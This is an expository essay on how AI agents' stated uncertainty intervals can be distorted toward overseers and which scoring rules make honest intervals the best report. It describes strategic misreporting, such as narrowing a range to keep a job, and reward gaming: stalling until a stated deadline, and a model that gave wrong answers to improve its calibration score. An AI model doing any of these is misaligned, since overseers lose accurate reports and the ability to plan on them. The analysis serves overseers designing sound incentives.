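# When AI systems overstate or understate their uncertainty to overseers

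## What is a stated interval, and when is it distorted?

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a web browser. People who give an agent a long task usually want to know beforehand how much time it will take. Suppose an overseer asks an agent how many hours it will need to move a company's records to a new database, and the agent answers that it will need between 84 and 116 hours, with 90% probability. The overseer reserves machines for 116 hours and promises the customer a completion date.

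The agent's answer is a stated interval, which is a range for an unknown quantity together with the probability the system claims that the quantity lies in that range. The claimed probability, here 90%, is the nominal level. An overseer is any person or program that scores the report, trains the system on it or acts on it. An agent can state a wider or narrower range than its information warrants, and an overseer that sees only the endpoints and the percentage cannot tell whether it has done so.

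In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded complete agent runs on four kinds of task, including software repair and managing a simulated warehouse. They then replayed each run up to every turn and asked the same model for a lower and an upper bound on the tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes), money, time or storage space it still needed. The model could also declare the task impossible. Software managers have long asked people for this kind of estimate. In *Better Sure than Safe?*, Jørgensen, Teigen and Moløkken give the example of a project manager who is 90% certain that a project will take between 8,000 and 12,000 work-hours.

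### Belief and report

The system's belief is the probability distribution that its own information supports. Its report is what it tells the overseer. In *What is a good forecast?*, Murphy (1993) made a similar distinction for weather forecasters, separating consistency (the match between a forecaster's judgment and the forecast), quality (the match between the forecast and the weather), and value (the benefit to people who use the forecast). A distorted interval fails on consistency, regardless of the outcome.

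Suppose the agent's belief about the hours is a normal distribution with mean 100 and standard deviation 10. Its honest 90% interval leaves out 5% at each end, so it is 100 ± 1.645 × 10, or 83.6 to 116.4 hours. If the agent states 90 to 110 as its 90% interval, it is narrowing, because it believes there is only a 68% chance that the hours fall in that range. If it states 70 to 130 as its 90% interval, it is widening, because it believes the chance is 99.7%.

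A stated interval misses when the true value falls outside it. Coverage is the share of stated intervals that contain the true value, and a system is calibrated when its coverage equals the nominal level. One miss proves little, because even the honest interval in the example is expected to miss one time in ten.

Coverage does not measure honesty either. Suppose tasks of this sort actually vary around 100 hours with a standard deviation of 20, so the agent's belief is too confident. Its honest interval will then cover only about 59% of cases. A second agent with the same belief doubles the width of its interval to avoid blame. It states 67.1 to 132.9 hours, which covers 90% of cases, so it is perfectly calibrated even though its reports are not honest.

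### Why neither calibration nor sharpness is enough

Calibration is easy to achieve if wide intervals carry no penalty. A range from minus infinity to plus infinity never misses, as Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) point out in *QuantSightBench*. Even exactly calibrated reports can be useless. In *Evaluating probabilistic software development effort estimates*, Jørgensen (2019) imagines an estimator who knows that 90% of past projects took less than 1,000 work-hours and so gives 1,000 hours as the 90% upper limit for every new project. The limit holds nine times in ten, but it doesn't help distinguish a large project from a small one.

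*Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) simulates the same problem. Each day has a number drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the day's outcome scatters around that number with standard deviation 1. The ideal forecaster knows the number. A "climatological" forecaster ignores it and issues the same long-run distribution every day, with mean 0 and variance 2. A standard calibration check records the percentile of the forecast at which each outcome falls. Over 10,000 draws, these percentiles were spread evenly for both forecasters, so the check could not distinguish them. But the ideal forecaster's 90% intervals are about 3.3 wide, while the climatological forecaster's are about 4.7 wide.

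They differ in sharpness, the narrowness of the stated intervals. Sharpness depends only on the forecasts, not on the outcomes, so anyone can state intervals as narrow as they like. In a study that Jørgensen reanalysed, 28 software professionals estimated thirty maintenance tasks. One of them gave 90% ranges whose width averaged a fifth of their midpoint, by far the narrowest in the group, and those ranges contained the actual effort for one task in ten.

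Gneiting and colleagues therefore ask for as much sharpness as possible subject to calibration. In practice, estimators tend to gain on one and lose on the other. Half of the professionals in the study gave 90% ranges directly. These covered about 66% of outcomes, with an average width of 1.12 times the midpoint. The others stated how likely the effort was to fall between half and double their best estimate. When converted into 90% ranges, their answers covered about 88% of outcomes, with an average width of 1.38 times the midpoint. Which group did better depends on how much the extra width hurts the person planning with it. Scoring rules such as the interval score, which adds a penalty for misses to the width, set how much extra width is acceptable to avoid a miss. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) recommends rules of this type because they reward both calibration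 and sharpness.

### Three causes of a wrong width

Current models mostly state ranges that are too narrow. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs are Overconfident* that stated 99% intervals contained the answer about 65% of the time. An interval can be too narrow or too wide because of poor self-knowledge, a habit left by training, or strategic distortion. An overseer would want to respond differently to each cause.

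**Poor self-knowledge** can make a stated interval wrong even when it faithfully reports the model's belief, because the belief is wrong. For example, models have little basis for estimating their own running time. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, notes that they have read how long tasks take people but have no access to their own generation speed or to the time elapsed while they write. When asked for single figures rather than ranges, GPT-5 overestimated its running time by a median factor of about 6, and the older GPT-4o by 3.6.

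Newer agents forecast better, but still not well. In *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026), three current agents forecast their running time on 222 tasks, again as single figures. The forecasts were typically off by a factor of 2.6 for Anthropic's Fable 5.1, 2.9 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 3.8 for its GPT-5.6 Sol, and most were too high.

A forecast that is too high looks just like padding. But the experiment attached no reward or penalty to the forecast, and another of its results favours ignorance as the explanation. When the agents looked back on a finished run with timestamps in view, Sol's estimates were off by a typical factor of only 1.07. With the timestamps and other time cues stripped out, the factor rose to 5.4. The direction of error also varies with the quantity. Lin and colleagues found that the models they tested underestimated what they still needed more often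 than they overestimated it, in every pairing of model and task. A general motive to leave slack should have pushed those figures up as well. (The two studies used different models, so this is suggestive at most.)

The width of a stated interval can also be a format the model learned in training. Lin and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on examples of ranges for Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and varied only how wide the example ranges were. When the widths were set at 10% of the remaining tokens, the trained model's own ranges covered 26% of outcomes. With a fixed width of 100 tokens they covered 47%, and with 1,000 tokens more than 90%. This shows that imitation can set the width, but not that the model's ranges misstated an underlying belief, because nobody measured one.

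People do this too. Jørgensen and colleagues asked four groups, 105 students in all, for ranges on one programming task, at nominal confidence levels of 50%, 75%, 90% and 99%. The median widths, as a multiple of the best estimate, were 0.8, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.7. If 0.8 was the right width for 50%, the width for 99% should have been about 3.1, assuming a normal distribution. In *The Ignorance of Confidence Levels in Minimum-Maximum Software Development Effort Intervals*, software developers who had to be 98% confident gave almost the same ranges as developers who had to be 80% confident. The students and developers seem to have given the range people normally give, with little regard for the percentage.

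**Strategic distortion** occurs when someone changes a report because of its expected consequences while their belief stays the same. *What Is a 'Good' Estimate?*, an essay in Communications of the ACM, describes how some project estimators lower their figures in advance to make them acceptable to decision makers. One developer told Jørgensen and colleagues that managers would take a very wide range for incompetence, and that it was better to miss more often than to give such a range. The developer knew that the honest range was wider but gave a narrower one because of how managers would react.

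### The test for strategic distortion

An overseer can use this definition to test for distortion without knowing what the agent believes. The overseer gives the agent the same task and information twice, changing only the consequences of its report. For example, the agent might state 83.6 to 116.4 when the range goes into a log that nobody uses, and 70 to 130 when it is penalized for every miss but not for a wide range. If its belief is the same both times, at least one of the ranges is distorted, because a belief has only one central 90% interval.

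A stated interval can be distorted without conscious intent. Training might produce an agent that widens its ranges whenever a prompt mentions a penalty for misses, even if its reasoning never involves deceiving anyone. The range would still depend on the consequences of a miss, and an overseer relying on it would still reserve the wrong number of hours.

Past training that punished misses may have left an agent with wide ranges, but that history alone doesn't show whether the distortion is strategic. It is strategic if the ranges narrow as soon as the penalty is removed, and a habit if they stay wide.

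The difficult part is holding the belief fixed. A warning that overruns are expensive may be evidence that tasks of this kind overrun, so an agent can reasonably change its belief in response. Higher stakes may also lead an agent to study the task for longer before answering and so gain more information. An agent also partly controls how long it takes. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko told agents to work for a set time, GPT-6 Astra appeared to finish and then explicitly slept in 14 of the 158 runs they could classify. It was following an instruction and had no forecast of its own to defend, but an agent could delay in the same way to make a padded range come true.

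Without such a change in consequences, a record of hits and misses often fits more than one explanation. In three industrial projects that Jørgensen and colleagues examined, developers gave minimum and maximum hours for each activity, with the understanding that the actual effort was very unlikely to fall outside that range. The ranges contained the actual effort 33%, 44% and 21% of the time. When student teams were asked for 90% ranges, theirs contained it 62% of the time on average. The researchers suggest that the professionals felt pressure to show skill by giving narrow ranges, while nobody expected narrow ranges from the students. That would make the gap between the groups strategic. But the students had also had lessons on overconfidence, which would explain the gap without any strategy.

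### What "belief" can mean for a language model

All this assumes that there is a belief for the report to depart from. That seems a safe assumption for a person, but philosophers disagree about whether it holds for a language model. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024) considers the argument that models have credences (degrees of belief) because they report them. This evidence is weak because models produce human language through mechanisms unlike those in people, so their reports may not carry the evidential weight that a person's would. The paper finds it more promising to argue that credences best explain what models can do, but concludes that at present they are at best one plausible explanation.

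*Are language models rational?* (2024) separates two further issues. A model's internal states might not represent the world at all and serve only to predict text. Even a state that does represent the world need not be a belief, because a belief is the kind of state that counts as correct only if it is true. Being able to learn facts from a model doesn't settle either issue, because people can also learn facts from an encyclopedia.

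The test above needs only some state, or at least some stable body of information, that bears on the quantity and does not change when the consequences do. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four criteria for calling an internal representation belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. For the agent with the database, accuracy would mean that the representation tracks how long tasks take. Coherence would rule out a higher probability of finishing within 110 hours than within 120. Uniformity would require the same way of reading the representation to work on other kinds of task. Use, which would require the representation to guide what the agent does, is probably the most informative criterion for an overseer. If the agent states 70 to 130 hours but schedules its own sub-tasks as though 116 were the limit, the schedule is evidence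 that its belief differs from its report.

If no representation meets these criteria, an overseer can still vary the consequences of the report while holding the model's information fixed, and check whether the report changes. If it does, the consequences affect the report, but the test doesn't establish whether the model believed anything.

### Who pays for a miss, and who pays for vagueness

Whether an agent gains by distorting its interval depends on how much misses and wide intervals hurt the agent, which may be quite different from how much they hurt the overseer.

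On a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, the scoring formula sets the penalties for missing the true value and for giving a wide interval. A benchmark that reports only coverage does not penalize width. *BAGEN* scores a miss as zero and a hit as 1 minus the ratio of the interval's width to the true value. If the task takes 100 hours, the honest interval of the running example scores 0.67, a range of 90 to 110 scores 0.80, and a range of 60 to 140 scores 0.20. The formula does not include the nominal level, so it does not measure whether ranges labelled 90% contain the true value 90% of the time.

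Human raters can penalize a vague range as soon as they read it, but they usually do so before anyone knows the true value, so any penalty for a miss comes late or never. Even raters who know the true value may not penalize a miss. In experiments with software professionals, Jørgensen found that they tended to see overly narrow ranges as a sign of competence and trustworthiness, even when they knew that the actual effort had fallen outside the range. The participants were judging other people's estimates, but if raters treat an AI system's ranges the same way, training on their ratings would reward narrower ranges.

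In deployment, the overseer bears the losses. If the database job takes 130 hours, the overseer breaks the promise to the customer, and if the agent says 50 to 200 hours, the overseer pays for idle machines. The agent loses nothing unless the overseer penalizes it by marking down the report, training on the outcome, or giving the next job to a different system.

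## Which scoring rules make the honest interval the best report?

An overseer that scores an agent's ranges can choose what a miss costs and what width costs, and some choices make the honest interval the agent's best report. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if a reporter who cares only about its expected score does best by reporting its belief. For intervals the usual choice is the interval score, which the statistician Robert Winkler proposed in 1972. If the agent states a range from l to u and the true value turns out to be y, the score is

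S = (u − l) + (2/α) × max(l − y, 0) + (2/α) × max(y − u, 0)

Lower scores are better. α is the nominal probability that the outcome falls outside the range, so for a 90% interval α is 0.1 and 2/α is 20. "Max" takes the larger of two numbers, so the penalty for each end is zero unless the outcome falls beyond it. Each hour of width adds one point to the agent's score, and each hour by which the job falls outside the range adds 20. If the agent states 80 to 120 hours and the job takes 105, its score is 40. If the job takes 130, its score is 40 + 20 × 10 = 240.

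AI benchmarks already use the rule. *FinBench* (2026) applies it to financial returns with 80% intervals, for which the multiplier is 10. It penalizes wide intervals, which it calls "cowardice", and tight intervals that miss, which it calls "recklessness".

### Why the best range leaves out 5% at each end

Suppose the agent considers raising the upper end of its range by one hour. It would lose one point for certain, but avoid losing about 20 points if the job runs past the upper end. The extra hour is therefore worth adding as long as the agent thinks the chance of running past is more than one in twenty.

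The calculus gives the same answer. Let f be the density of the agent's belief about the true value Y. The expected score is

E[S] = (u − l) + (2/α) ∫ (l − y) f(y) dy + (2/α) ∫ (y − u) f(y) dy

where the first integral runs over values below l and the second over values above u. Differentiating at each end gives

∂E[S]/∂u = 1 − (2/α) P(Y > u)

∂E[S]/∂l = −1 + (2/α) P(Y < l)

Both first derivatives are zero when P(Y > u) and P(Y < l) each equal α/2, which is 5% for a 90% interval. The second derivatives, (2/α) f(u) and (2/α) f(l), are never negative, so this is a minimum. The argument requires only that the belief have a finite mean, so the distribution need not be normal.

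Neither derivative contains the other end of the range, so the agent can choose each end separately. Allen, Burnello and Ziegel (2025), in *Assessing the conditional calibration of interval forecasts*, write the interval score as the sum of two scores for quantiles (a quantile is the value below which a given share of the probability lies). A 90% interval is then a pair of forecasts of the 5% and 95% quantiles. The multiplier has to match the nominal level, because a different multiplier makes a different pair of quantiles the best report.

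### What a distorted range costs

The agent in the running example has a belief with mean 100 and standard deviation 10. The table gives the score it should expect from reporting each of five ranges, all labelled 90%.

| Stated range (hours) | Chance of holding the true value | Width | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91.8 to 108.2 (half the honest width) | 59% | 16.4 | 62.7 |
| 90 to 110 | 68% | 20 | 53.3 |
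| 83.6 to 116.4 (honest) | 90% | 32.9 | 41.3 |
| 80 to 120 | 95% | 40 | 43.4 |
| 67.1 to 132.9 (double the honest width) | 99.9% | 65.8 | 65.8 |

Mild padding is cheap. Stating 80 to 120 adds 3.6 hours at each end and costs the agent 2.1 points, while cutting 3.6 hours from each end would cost it 3.2. The gap grows with the size of the change: cutting 6.4 hours from each end, to 90 to 110, costs 12.1 points, and adding 6.4 hours costs only 6.0. An extra hour at one end can never cost more than the one point charged for width. An hour cut from an end can cost up to nine points as the range closes in on the middle, and a single figure of 100 hours would have an expected score of about 160. (Doubling the width comes out slightly worse than halving it only because doubling moves each end twice as far.)

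So the interval score makes the honest interval the best report, but nearby intervals score almost as well on average. An agent with another reason to avoid misses would do better to state 80 to 120 if that reason is worth more than about two points to it.

### Which 90% interval?

A request for "a 90% interval" does not specify a single range. Under the agent's belief, the range from 83.6 to 116.4 hours has a 90% chance of containing the true value, but so does the range from 0 to 112.8 hours. A feature of a belief is elicitable if some scoring rule gives an honest report of it a better expected score than any dishonest one. *Scoring Interval Forecasts* (Brehmer and Gneiting, 2020) shows which kinds of interval are elicitable.

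**The equal-tailed interval**, which leaves out the same probability at each end, is elicitable, as the derivation above shows. Many rules make it the best report, since a rule can measure width and misses on a stretched scale where an hour counts for more in some places than in others. Brehmer and Gneiting prove that only Winkler's score meets two natural conditions, apart from changes that cannot affect which report is best, such as multiplying every score by ten. The first condition is that adding the same number of hours to the range and the outcome leaves the score unchanged, so an hour must count equally everywhere. The second is that swapping high for low also leaves the score unchanged, so the penalties at both ends must be equal. The first condition can be replaced by requiring the rule to be smooth and to scale with the units, so that a switch from hours to minutes multiplies every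 score by 60.

The property **"any interval with 90% coverage"** is not elicitable. Suppose the length of the database job depends on which of two servers the company uses. For server A the agent has its usual belief, and for server B it expects a mean of 95 hours with a standard deviation of about 8.7. The range 83.6 to 116.4 has a 90% chance of containing the job's length on either server. The range 85 to 120 has a 91% chance on A and an 87% chance on B, so it is not a 90% interval on either. A rule that rewards honesty must therefore give it a worse expected score than the first range on both servers.

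Now suppose the agent doesn't know which server the company will use and gives B a probability of 28%. Both ranges now have a 90% chance, so both are honest and should have equal expected scores. But the agent's expected score for a range is a weighted average of that range's expected scores for A and B. Since 83.6 to 116.4 has the higher expected score for each server, it also has the higher average, so no rule can satisfy both demands.

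*Forecast Evaluation of Quantiles, Prediction Intervals, and other Set-Valued Functionals* (Fissler, Frongillo and colleagues, 2019) proves that asking for an interval with at least a 90% chance of containing the true value does not help. It also shows that a rule can elicit all such intervals at once. The agent would then have to state, for every possible lower end, how high the upper end must go, which is a much longer report than two numbers.

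Brehmer and Gneiting prove that no scoring rule elicits **the shortest interval** with 90% coverage once the possible beliefs are varied enough. This seems like the interval an overseer should want, since it is as sharp as the nominal level allows. It is the same as the equal-tailed interval when the belief is symmetric with a single peak, as in the running example, but the two differ when the belief is skewed.

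One of their examples can be put in terms of days. Suppose the agent gives 90% probability to finishing within one day, with all times in that day equally likely, and 10% to taking between two and five days. Its shortest 90% interval is 0 to 1 day. Now suppose it gives 1% weight to another belief, in which the 90% is spread evenly over the first two days. The first day then holds only 89.55%, and the shortest 90% interval jumps to 0 to 2 days. Expected scores change gradually as the belief shifts, so if 0 to 1 day was strictly better than 0 to 2 days before, it is still better after a small enough shift, even though the honest answer has changed.

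A rule that penalizes an interval by its width, plus a fixed amount for each miss, comes close to making the honest interval the best report. In *On the Comparison of Interval Forecasts*, Askanazi, Diebold and colleagues (2018) show that the best report under such a rule has equal density at its two ends, as the shortest interval generally does, but that its coverage depends on the agent's belief. In the running example, a miss penalty of 97 points makes the 90% interval the best report. If the agent's standard deviation were 20 instead of 10, the same penalty would make a 75% interval best.

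Brehmer and Gneiting left one case open, that of distributions that give some density to every value, such as mixtures of normal distributions. This case matters because it includes many realistic beliefs.

These results matter for how an overseer words its request. Askanazi and colleagues compare two 75% intervals for a skewed quantity between 0 and 1 whose most likely values are near 0. The first is the shortest interval, with a width of 0.13 and exactly 75% coverage. The second has a width of 0.19 and covers only 70%, but its endpoints are closer to those of the equal-tailed interval. The second gets an interval score of 0.26 and the first gets 0.29, where lower is better. A forecaster that reported the shortest interval, which is what a request for "a 75% interval" seems to mean, would therefore score worse than one that reported a wider, miscalibrated interval.

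Qin and Andriushchenko ask each model for two bounds that it believes have a 90% chance of enclosing the answer. Many ranges satisfy that request, but their scoring rule favours the equal-tailed one. An overseer can ask for that range specifically by requesting a lower bound with a 5% chance of being too high and an upper bound with a 5% chance of being too low. Askanazi and colleagues would replace intervals with full probability distributions, for which proper scoring rules are well established.

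Even a well-worded request can leave several intervals tied for the best expected score when the quantity is a whole number. Brehmer and Gneiting give an example with outcomes 0, 1, 2 and 3, which have probabilities of 10%, 40%, 40% and 10%. At the 80% level, the ranges 1 to 2, 0 to 2, 1 to 3 and 0 to 3 all have an expected interval score of 3. An agent with this forecast for the number of failed test runs, for example, could report the widest range without worsening its expected score.

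### Quantities of different sizes

When an overseer averages interval scores over many tasks, the largest quantities dominate the average, because a job ten times as long tends to have a range ten times as wide. Qin and Andriushchenko, whose questions have answers from below 1 to above 100,000, take logarithms of both ends of the range and of the true value before applying the formula. The width term becomes log u − log l, which depends only on the ratio of the two ends, so a range of 83.6 to 116.4 hours gets the same width penalty as one of 836 to 1,164.

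The honest equal-tailed interval is still the best report, because taking logarithms preserves order, so the chance that the true value lies below l equals the chance that its logarithm lies below log l. Allen and colleagues note that the interval score extends in this way to other non-decreasing transformations. The penalty for padding does change, though. Adding an hour below 83.6 is penalized more than adding an hour above 116.4, and a lower end of zero gives an infinite score.

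### What the guarantee assumes

The proof shows that the honest interval minimizes the score an agent expects given its own belief, but the score it actually gets may be very different. The overconfident agent from the previous section believes the hours have a standard deviation of 10, when it is actually 20. Its honest intervals will average about 125 points. If it doubles their width to avoid blame, they will average about 82, although its belief implies that the wider intervals should score worse. Training on the interval score would therefore push this agent towards wider intervals whether or not its belief improved.

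The agent must also judge reports only by their expected score. With the honest interval, it has about a 5% chance of scoring above 100. Widening the interval to 80–120 cuts that chance to about 2%, so an agent that particularly dislikes large penalties may prefer the wider interval.

The overseer has to observe the outcome. If the overseer stops each job that reaches the upper end of the range, it never learns how far the job would have overrun and cannot base a penalty on that distance.

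Proper scoring rules assume that the agent cannot change the outcome to fit its report, an assumption that is easy to overlook with AI systems. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) describes what can happen when this assumption fails, though it uses single confidence figures rather than intervals. It trained language models on the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one). This rule is proper when the forecaster cannot affect the result, but these models also chose the answers. One model's accuracy fell from 11.4% to 0.13%, while its Brier score improved from 0.34 to 0.0009, where 0 is perfect. A model can get such a score by answering wrongly almost every time and stating almost no confidence.

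As a remedy, *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) proposes adding a reward for correctness to the Brier term. It proves that, among calibrated reports, the combined reward is highest for the answer most likely to be right. In the 2026 comparison, a reward of this form brought accuracy to 18.9%, compared with 21.3% for a reward based on correctness alone.

An agent forecasting its own running time can game the score in a similar way. It could state exactly 130 hours, finish early and wait until 130 hours have passed, for a perfect interval score of zero. The overseer could also add a penalty for each hour the job takes. Because this penalty depends only on the outcome, the honest interval is still the best report for an agent that cannot affect its running time. To deter an agent that can, the penalty would have to exceed 20 points an hour, because each hour of waiting takes 20 points off the interval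 score while the running time is still below the stated range.

Finally, the report must not affect anything the agent values other than its score. Suppose the overseer gives the job to another system whenever the upper end exceeds 110 hours. Lowering that end from 116.4 to 110 reduces the agent's expected score by about 6 points, so the agent gains by narrowing the interval if it values keeping the job more than those points.

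## When does it pay to widen an interval, and when to narrow it?

The interval score penalizes a large miss more than a small one, but many real penalties are the same for both. A contract may set a fixed fee for breaking a promised date, and a benchmark may count each range only as a hit or a miss. Suppose the overseer deducts k points for each hour of width and a flat C points for a miss of any size. *Decision Approach and Empirical Bayes FCR-Controlling Interval for Mixed Prior Model* (2009) traces this kind of rule to a 1976 paper by Faith. Under such a rule, the same agent may gain by widening its range on one job and narrowing it on the next.

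### A flat charge for a miss

If the agent states a range from l to u, its expected cost is

E = k(u − l) + C × [P(Y < l) + P(Y > u)]

Raising the upper end by one hour costs k points. It saves C points if the job happens to end within that extra hour, which has a probability of about f(u), the density of the agent's belief at u. So the hour is worth adding as long as C × f(u) is greater than k. The same reasoning holds at the lower end, and the best range therefore satisfies

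f(l) = f(u) = k/C

with the density falling as each end moves outwards. For a normal belief with standard deviation σ, solving this equation gives a range centred on the mean, with half-width

h = σ √(2 ln(C / (kσ√(2π))))

If the logarithm is zero or negative, the best half-width is zero and the agent does best to state a single figure.

With k = 1 and the running example's σ of 10 hours, a miss charge of 100 gives a half-width of 16.6 hours and about 90% coverage, so the agent reports almost exactly its honest 90% interval. A charge of 1,000 gives 27.2 hours and about 99% coverage. A charge of 30 gives 6 hours and about 45%, and with any charge below 25 the agent states only "100 hours", with no range. The nominal level does not appear in the formula, so the agent would give the same ranges if the overseer had asked for 50% intervals.

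For a normal belief, the honest 90% interval is the agent's best choice only when C is about 9.7 times kσ. If C is larger than that, the agent gains by widening the interval, and if it is smaller, by narrowing it. For fixed C and k, the direction of the distortion therefore depends on σ, the agent's own uncertainty. The table keeps C at 100 and k at 1.

| σ (hours) | Honest 90% half-width | Best half-width | Coverage of the best range | Expected cost, honest | Expected cost, best |
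|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.3 | 4.9 | 99% | 16.6 | 11.2 |
| 10 | 16.4 | 16.6 | 90% | 42.9 | 42.9 |
| 20 | 32.9 | 23.5 | 76% | 75.8 | 71.0 |
| 30 | 49.3 | 22.7 | 55% | 108.7 | 90.3 |
| 40 | 65.8 | 0 | 0% | 141.6 | 100 |

The agent makes its intervals too wide for jobs it understands well and too narrow for jobs it understands badly. In a batch with equal numbers of jobs at σ = 2 and σ = 17, the two distortions nearly cancel, and overall coverage is about 90%. The best half-width grows until σ reaches about 24 hours, then shrinks, reaching zero when σ is about 40 hours.

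When σ is 40, even the most likely hour has slightly less than a 1% chance of being the one in which the job ends. Including that hour in the interval reduces the penalty for missing by slightly less than one point on average, but adds one point to the penalty for width. Any other hour would reduce the penalty for missing by even less. So the agent reports a zero-width interval and accepts the 100-point penalty for missing. An overseer who sees "exactly 100 hours" would naturally take it for confidence, even though the agent knows very little about when the job will end.

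### The paradox of Casella, Hwang and Robert

Statisticians ran into the same problem when they tried to rank methods for estimating an average. *A Paradox in Decision-Theoretic Interval Estimation* (Casella, Hwang and Robert, 1993) examined the linear penalty for width and missed coverage using Student's t interval, the textbook interval for the mean of a normal population whose spread is unknown. That interval gets wider as the data get more scattered. *Better bootstrap t confidence intervals for the mean* (2025) recounts a paradox that the statistician James Berger had described to Casella and colleagues. Under the linear penalty, the textbook interval can lose to one that shrinks to zero length whenever the sample is scattered enough.

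Askanazi and colleagues compare a single point with the honest interval for a normal forecast. With the penalties in the table, the point scores better once σ exceeds about 27 hours. The agent's best report is still a range, narrower than the honest interval, until σ reaches 40 hours, when it becomes a single point.

Casella and colleagues fix this by replacing the linear penalty for width with a function S(width) that rises towards a limit, while a hit scores 1. According to madhadron's *Asymptotically heavier tailed distributions*, a short commentary on the 1993 paper, the limit has to be exactly 1. A zero-width interval has no penalty but practically never hits, so it scores about 0. If the limit were above 1, a very uncertain agent would need an interval so wide that the penalty would exceed the score for a certain hit, and the zero-width interval would again score better. If the limit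 were below 1, an unlimited interval would guarantee a positive score, and a sufficiently uncertain agent would state that instead.

One function with the right limit is width / (width + λ), where the overseer picks the constant λ. With λ at 100 hours, the agent's best range is 79.7 to 120.3 hours when σ is 10, and 22.7 to 177.3 hours when σ is 40. The range no longer collapses, but these two ranges cover about 96% and 95%. If the agent's belief is normally distributed, its best range covers at least about 94% whatever the value of λ. An agent asked for a 90% interval would therefore report one that is too wide.

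Kabaila (2012), in *Note on a paradox in decision-theoretic interval estimation*, found that dividing the width by σ also removes the paradox, and that with the right constant it restores the textbook interval. In the agent's case, σ then drops out of the logarithm and coverage is the same for every job. But the overseer would have to know σ, which it wanted to learn from the interval. If it asked the agent for σ, the agent could overstate it to reduce the penalty for a wide interval. Kabaila does not recommend extending the rule to other problems, and prefers to set a minimum coverage and look for the intervals with the shortest average width that achieve it.

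### Other mixtures of width and hits

Some benchmarks multiply the scores for accuracy and width instead of adding them. In *BAGEN*, a miss scores zero, and a hit scores less as the range gets wider. A single point scores zero under this rule, so the agent has no reason to collapse its range to a point, but it still has a reason to narrow it. If we take the true value in *BAGEN*'s formula as 100 hours for simplicity, the agent's best range covers about 87% when σ is 10 and about 70% when σ is 20. Askanazi and colleagues discuss a similar rule and show that its best coverage also depends on the forecaster's belief.

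Forecasters of wind power and electricity prices have used a score called the Coverage Width-based Criterion. It takes the average width of a batch of intervals and multiplies it by a penalty factor if the intervals cover too few outcomes, so lower scores are better. *Discussion of “Prediction intervals for short-term wind farm generation forecasts”* (Pinson and Tastu, 2014) shows that intervals containing no information can score better than correct ones. In its example, outcomes lie between 0 and 1, mostly near the two ends, and the correct 90% interval runs from 0.017 to 0.983, which gives a score of 0.966. A forecaster can instead report the whole range from 0 to 1 nine times in ten and the single value 0.5 the tenth time. This also covers 90% of outcomes but scores 0.9.

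An even simpler weakness of the formula is that it gives the best possible score, zero, to a forecaster who states a single value every time, because the average width is then zero and multiplying it by any penalty still gives zero. *Practical Global and Local Bounds in Gaussian Process Regression via Chaining* (2025) nevertheless uses a version of the criterion as its main measure. *Distribution-Aware Conformal Prediction* (2026) describes Winkler's interval score as a closer fit to its goals for an interval, partly because the penalty grows with the distance of the miss.

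### The wrong multiplier

An overseer who uses the interval score can also set the wrong penalty for misses. A 90% interval calls for a penalty of 20 points for each hour by which the job falls outside the range. If the penalty is m points instead, the agent will extend each end of its range until the chance of going past it is 1/m, so the range covers 1 − 2/m. A penalty of 5 points gives 60% coverage and a range of 91.6 to 108.4 hours, while a penalty of 100 points gives 98% coverage and a range of 76.7 to 123.3 hours. At 2 points or below, the agent states only its median.

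An overseer could easily make this mistake by copying *FinBench*'s multiplier of 10, which is right for 80% intervals, while asking for 90% intervals. That would reward the agent for reporting 87.2 to 112.8 hours, which is an 80% interval.

A wrong multiplier does less harm than a flat charge because it produces the same coverage whatever the agent's uncertainty. An overseer who discovers that the multiplier has been 5 can relabel all the old ranges as 60% intervals. Overseers can't make this correction under a flat charge, because coverage in the table varies from 0% to 99% and they don't know which σ produced each range.

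Someone might also change the multiplier on purpose. *Better bootstrap t confidence intervals for the mean* compares eleven ways of computing a 95% confidence interval from ten observations. With the correct multiplier of 40, the best score went to a method that covered the mean only 89% of the time. With a multiplier of 200, which is the correct one for 99% intervals, a method with 94% coverage scored the same as one with 96%. Raising the multiplier can make sense for ranking methods that do not react to the ranking, but an agent that knew about the higher multiplier would report its 99% interval instead of its 95% interval.

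### When late costs more than early

A customer usually minds a late job more than an early one. Askanazi and colleagues give a version of the interval score with a separate multiplier for each side. The best range then leaves out a probability of one over the multiplier at each end. Suppose each hour above the range adds 100 points to the penalty and each hour below it adds about 11. The agent should leave out 1% at the top and 9% at the bottom, and report 86.6 to 123.3 hours. This range covers 90%, as does the equal-tailed interval of 83.6 to 116.4 hours, so coverage alone would not show that it has shifted upwards.

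Flat penalties can also differ between late and early jobs. If the agent loses 1,000 points when a job finishes after the range, 100 when it finishes before the range, and one point per hour of width, the best range is 83.4 to 127.2 hours, so the agent widens only the late side.

Both rules fail if the penalty for finishing early is too small. Under the interval score, if the overseer doesn't penalize early finishes, the agent can state "1,000 to 1,000 hours". That range has no width and the agent will never finish late, so it gets a perfect score of zero. Under flat penalties, cutting the early penalty from 100 points to 30 has much the same effect. The agent can state a single, absurdly late figure and lose 30 points, while it would lose about 45 with the best sensible range. An overseer who wants a usable lower bound has to penalize the agent for finishing below it, even if an early finish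 does the customer no harm.

### A cap on width

The overseer might instead limit the width, say to 20 hours, and reward hits. The best report under such a rule is the range of the permitted length that is most likely to contain the outcome, which Brehmer and Gneiting call the modal interval. They prove that hit-or-miss scoring elicits this interval and that, for broad classes of beliefs, essentially no other rule does.

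The agent will always use the full 20 hours, since it isn't penalized for width within the cap. It reports 90 to 110 whether its standard deviation is 2, 10 or 40 hours, and that range covers almost all of its probability distribution in the first case, 68% in the second and 20% in the third. If the overseer reads the range as a 90% interval, it is too wide in the first case and too narrow in the other two. The overseer can tell from the range where the agent expects the outcome to fall, but not how sure the agent is.

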